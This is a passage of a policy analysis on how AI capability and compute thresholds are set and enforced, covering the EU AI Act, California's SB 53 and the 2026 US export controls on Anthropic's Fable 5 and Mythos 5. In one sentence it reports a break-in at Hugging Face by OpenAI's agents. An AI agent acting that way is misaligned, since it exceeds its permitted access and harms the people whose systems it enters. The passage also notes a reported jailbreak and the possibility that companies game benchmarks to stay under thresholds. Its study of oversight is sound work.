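Events in 2026 gave each side some support. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical cyber capability even though this meant burdensome restrictions, so a company will sometimes announce that it has crossed a threshold despite the consequences, at least when the evidence is strong. Nine months after removing most of the consequences of meeting its AI research threshold, Anthropic declared that it had met it. That fits Karnofsky's view that companies find it easier to be candid when candour burdens them less, but the public also gets less protection from a declaration that requires little of the company.

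Another way to reduce the conflict of interest is to keep the consequences and have outsiders judge the evidence. The outsiders would need a measure they could apply to every company.

### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to measure capability thresholds. They want a minimum standard that outsiders can check and that any company may exceed. They treat cyber, biology and AI research differently because the evidence differs.

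For cyber, they estimate expected harm with and without the model, then multiply the difference by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if the developer restricts access, and 2 if the developer publishes the weights.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks of some kind each year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Expected harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $200 million a year. If a public model raises the success rate to 1.5%, expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $100 million. If restricted access cuts exposure to a fifth of what it would be with public access, the model adds $20 million.

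The answer depends heavily on the number of attacks. If the public model also let criminals make 20,000 attacks, expected harm would be $600 million, of which the model would add $400 million. The number matters because models that can attack without human help could make many more attempts than people.

For their real estimate, Anterola and colleagues start from a global cost of cybercrime of about $500 billion a year. They calculate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add under different kinds of access:

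| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with extra safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Auditors could usefully ask whether safeguards achieve that reduction, but the figures are weak. The exposure factors are the researchers' guesses, and the $500 billion starting point could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate also leaves out the help AI gives defenders.

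Another weakness is that most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, not sophisticated attacks. In the same calculation, a model that never completed the 32-step attack would still add about $50 billion a year in harm. A $1 billion limit would therefore also apply to much weaker models, and would do little to identify when a model becomes capable of sophisticated attacks.

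The researchers propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole 32-step attack with a budget of 100 million tokens, rather than using the dollar estimate as the trigger. No model in their comparison from before April 2026 had done so. That month, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, on the later count. A common rule would have covered both models, but only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold.

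To avoid relying on one lucky run, the researchers require the lower end of a statistical interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. The rule would also have triggered too late by OpenAI's own standard. GPT-5.3-Codex failed all ten attempts, but OpenAI was already treating it as High.

Anterola and colleagues decline to set a numerical threshold for biology. They would want expert estimates showing that a model greatly increases the chance of completing an attack, perhaps doubling it, and that the increase comes from the difficult practical stages. Nobody has produced suitable estimates, and researchers could not check such estimates against real cases because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare. In cyber, researchers can use records of real attacks to correct a bad estimate.

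The proposed threshold for AI research is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. This reconciles two company rules that look different but can both amount to one extra year of progress. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for several months, which gives fifteen months of progress in three if "several" means three.

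Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. In Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the rate of 16.4 points a year between two earlier Claude models, but well short of five times.

Outsiders could repeat this calculation, which makes it the most usable of the three proposals. But it cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, because a company may have bought more computing power. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. And the test measures only past progress, so it could not have accounted for the forecast behind Anthropic's declaration in November.

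## Capability or compute as the trigger in law

Few capability tests are exact enough for a court to apply, so most AI laws start with a threshold number of computing operations. The main laws also use capability. In the EU and California, compute largely determines which models or developers the law covers, and capability then helps determine what a developer must do about a particular model.

### The laws as written

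The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The legal test is therefore capability, but the Act presumes that a model meets it if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

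When a developer notifies the Commission, it can contest this classification by arguing that its model, because of its particular characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The company with the very large translation model in the earlier example might try this, if the law counted so narrow a model as general-purpose. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It weighs benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of business users, among other things. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

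This test picks out models near the frontier, whether or not they are dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, deals with danger more directly. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must explain how it decides whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, it defines tiers by capability, and it may also include risk estimates or the model's tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company may use other criteria only for risks outside the Code's core list, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

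The requirement for an unreached tier can force a company to change its framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, so the company would have to add one for a model like Astra, which reached Critical.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The law does not set the level of these thresholds, but large developers must follow their own frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They can still weaken a threshold,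 but they must publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The report notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

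The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers of models above it had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results to the government. The order set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, an early attempt to adjust a compute threshold for the kind of danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

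### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate it cheaply from the model's design or from records of hardware use. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. A developer can also forecast the total and tighten security before such a run begins.

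Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A cloud provider can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the model's design, whereas a capability test may require access to both. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model. This matters because companies are under pressure, as described above, not to declare that they have crossed a threshold.

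Finally, training compute tracks training cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same point against those who would test capabilities directly. Without some filter, every new model would need expensive evaluations, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Most of those evaluations would be of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Nobody can measure other possible filters, such as the number of users, until after release.

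Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures danger: they call it a very crude proxy for risk.

### The case against

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He questioned whether the trigger should depend on cost and computation or whether lawmakers should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in Transformer). He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

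A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The two decisions can be reconciled because SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties, including the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude trigger should carry only light duties and that heavier duties need a better measure of risk. By that reasoning, Newsom's objection applies more strongly to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

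Technical criticism of compute triggers has grown since. Epoch AI, a research organisation, raised three issues in an article written with staff of Google DeepMind, a company that such laws regulate. One is that some uses of compute improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o, which Epoch believes is o1's base model, scored 48%. Epoch thinks the extra training in reasoning probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's original training, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Spending the same extra compute on more of the original training would have changed little.

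Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total compute. That advice is now out of date, as Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. California and the EU are right to count later training as well, but a simple sum still gives every operation equal weight. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, could therefore perform like one that used between 3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26.

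Epoch also raises the problem of compute that the law leaves out. In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a large "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Legal counts typically include only the student's own training. A company that trained the teacher itself may already be above the threshold because of that model, but a rival that trains a student on the teacher's answers may not be. The EU counts the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models, but the Biden order did not.

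The remaining issue is that tools added after training, such as a web browser or a coding environment, make a model more capable without increasing its training compute.

### How a fixed number ages

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a constant factor each year, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^*t*

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. The table shows how much compute it would take in later years if the requirement fell by a factor of three or six each year. Both rates are assumptions.

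| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After one year, a new model with this ability would fall below California's compute threshold in either case, and after three years a new one would also fall below the EU's. By then, the training run that cost $70 million would cost about $2.6 million at the slower rate, not counting any fall in the price of computation.

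Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more training compute. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, even as it misses a growing number of capable ones below it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission, which has the power to change the figure, had not committed to one.

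These two trends would require moving the threshold in opposite directions. It should rise if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests, but fall if the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. If it fell at the faster rate, it would within three years cover models that cost about $300,000 to train, and a university laboratory could then have the same duties as a frontier company.

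Transformer's defence of compute thresholds deliberately addresses only the first appearance of a dangerous ability, leaving aside the aim of controlling that ability after it has spread. Erosion of the thresholds does little harm to the first aim, since new abilities have tended to appear first in the models that used the most compute. It does much more harm to a law with the second aim.

### Compute first, capability second

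Heim and Koessler propose two stages, as does Transformer. Every model above a compute threshold would undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards its developer must adopt. Other fields work this way. US environmental regulators, for example, check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before ordering a full study of the risk.

The design uses each measure well. If a harmless model crosses the compute line, its developer has to do some testing and little else. But a dangerous model below the line never reaches the second stage. The biology model in the earlier example would not have to be tested under either the EU's figure or California's.

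The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly solves this problem, but only if someone notices the danger and tells the Commission. SB 53 includes no such power. Some versions of SB 1047 covered any model about as capable as those above the compute line, an approach Transformer concedes is "a bit of a fudge". That approach is circular, because a developer would have to test its model to find out whether it was required to test it.

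Tests on a finished model also come too late to prevent harm during development or testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Heim and Koessler therefore allow some precautions to start at the compute threshold and let the developer drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. After release, users can add tools or train the model further, so earlier test results may no longer hold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would add checks for major changes after training, incident reports and the power to revise the criteria.

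The doubts about measurement discussed above also apply to the second stage. Neither the EU nor California sets the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, so companies largely choose it themselves.

### A federal threshold that nobody outside can read

The US government now has its own capability threshold. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that does not mention training compute. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

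Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

The government had finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) does report one exclusion. In August, the White House told developers that the programme would not cover models with openly published weights, so it leaves out releases that a developer cannot take back.

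Publishing the test questions would make them easy to train for and might reveal what the government can do in cyberspace. Semafor's *View* adds that the science is too immature for the government to be hiding a reliable test, and that the real value of early access is a head start on offence and defence. These are reasons to hide the tests, but De Mooy objects to hiding the threshold. The government long published the key length used in its encryption export rules but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the same for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will face review. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would return to a public threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

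### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government restricted two models by other means. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

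According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the report to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

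Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and the public record is thin. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a security researcher who had seen the work disputed that it was a jailbreak. According to another account, from a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic denied that the government had ever raised this concern.

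On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again after determining that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the department lifted the controls on both models four days later. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

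Capability was part of the reason for the controls, since a jailbreak of a model that was poor at hacking would not have caused alarm. But the best-supported account is that officials acted on a report that safeguards had failed, and Lutnick based his first relaxation of the controls on a judgement about safeguards. No official announced that the models had crossed a defined capability threshold.

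The legal grounds did not supply one either. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where goods might reach foreign military intelligence. The firm considers it new both to control a model itself and to treat remote access as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

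The government had not published a threshold before it acted. The June order had called for one, but the deadline was still seven weeks away and the result was to be classified. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Such a control would apply to every developer. If Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a threshold set at the ability shown in the demonstration would have covered GPT-5.5 too.
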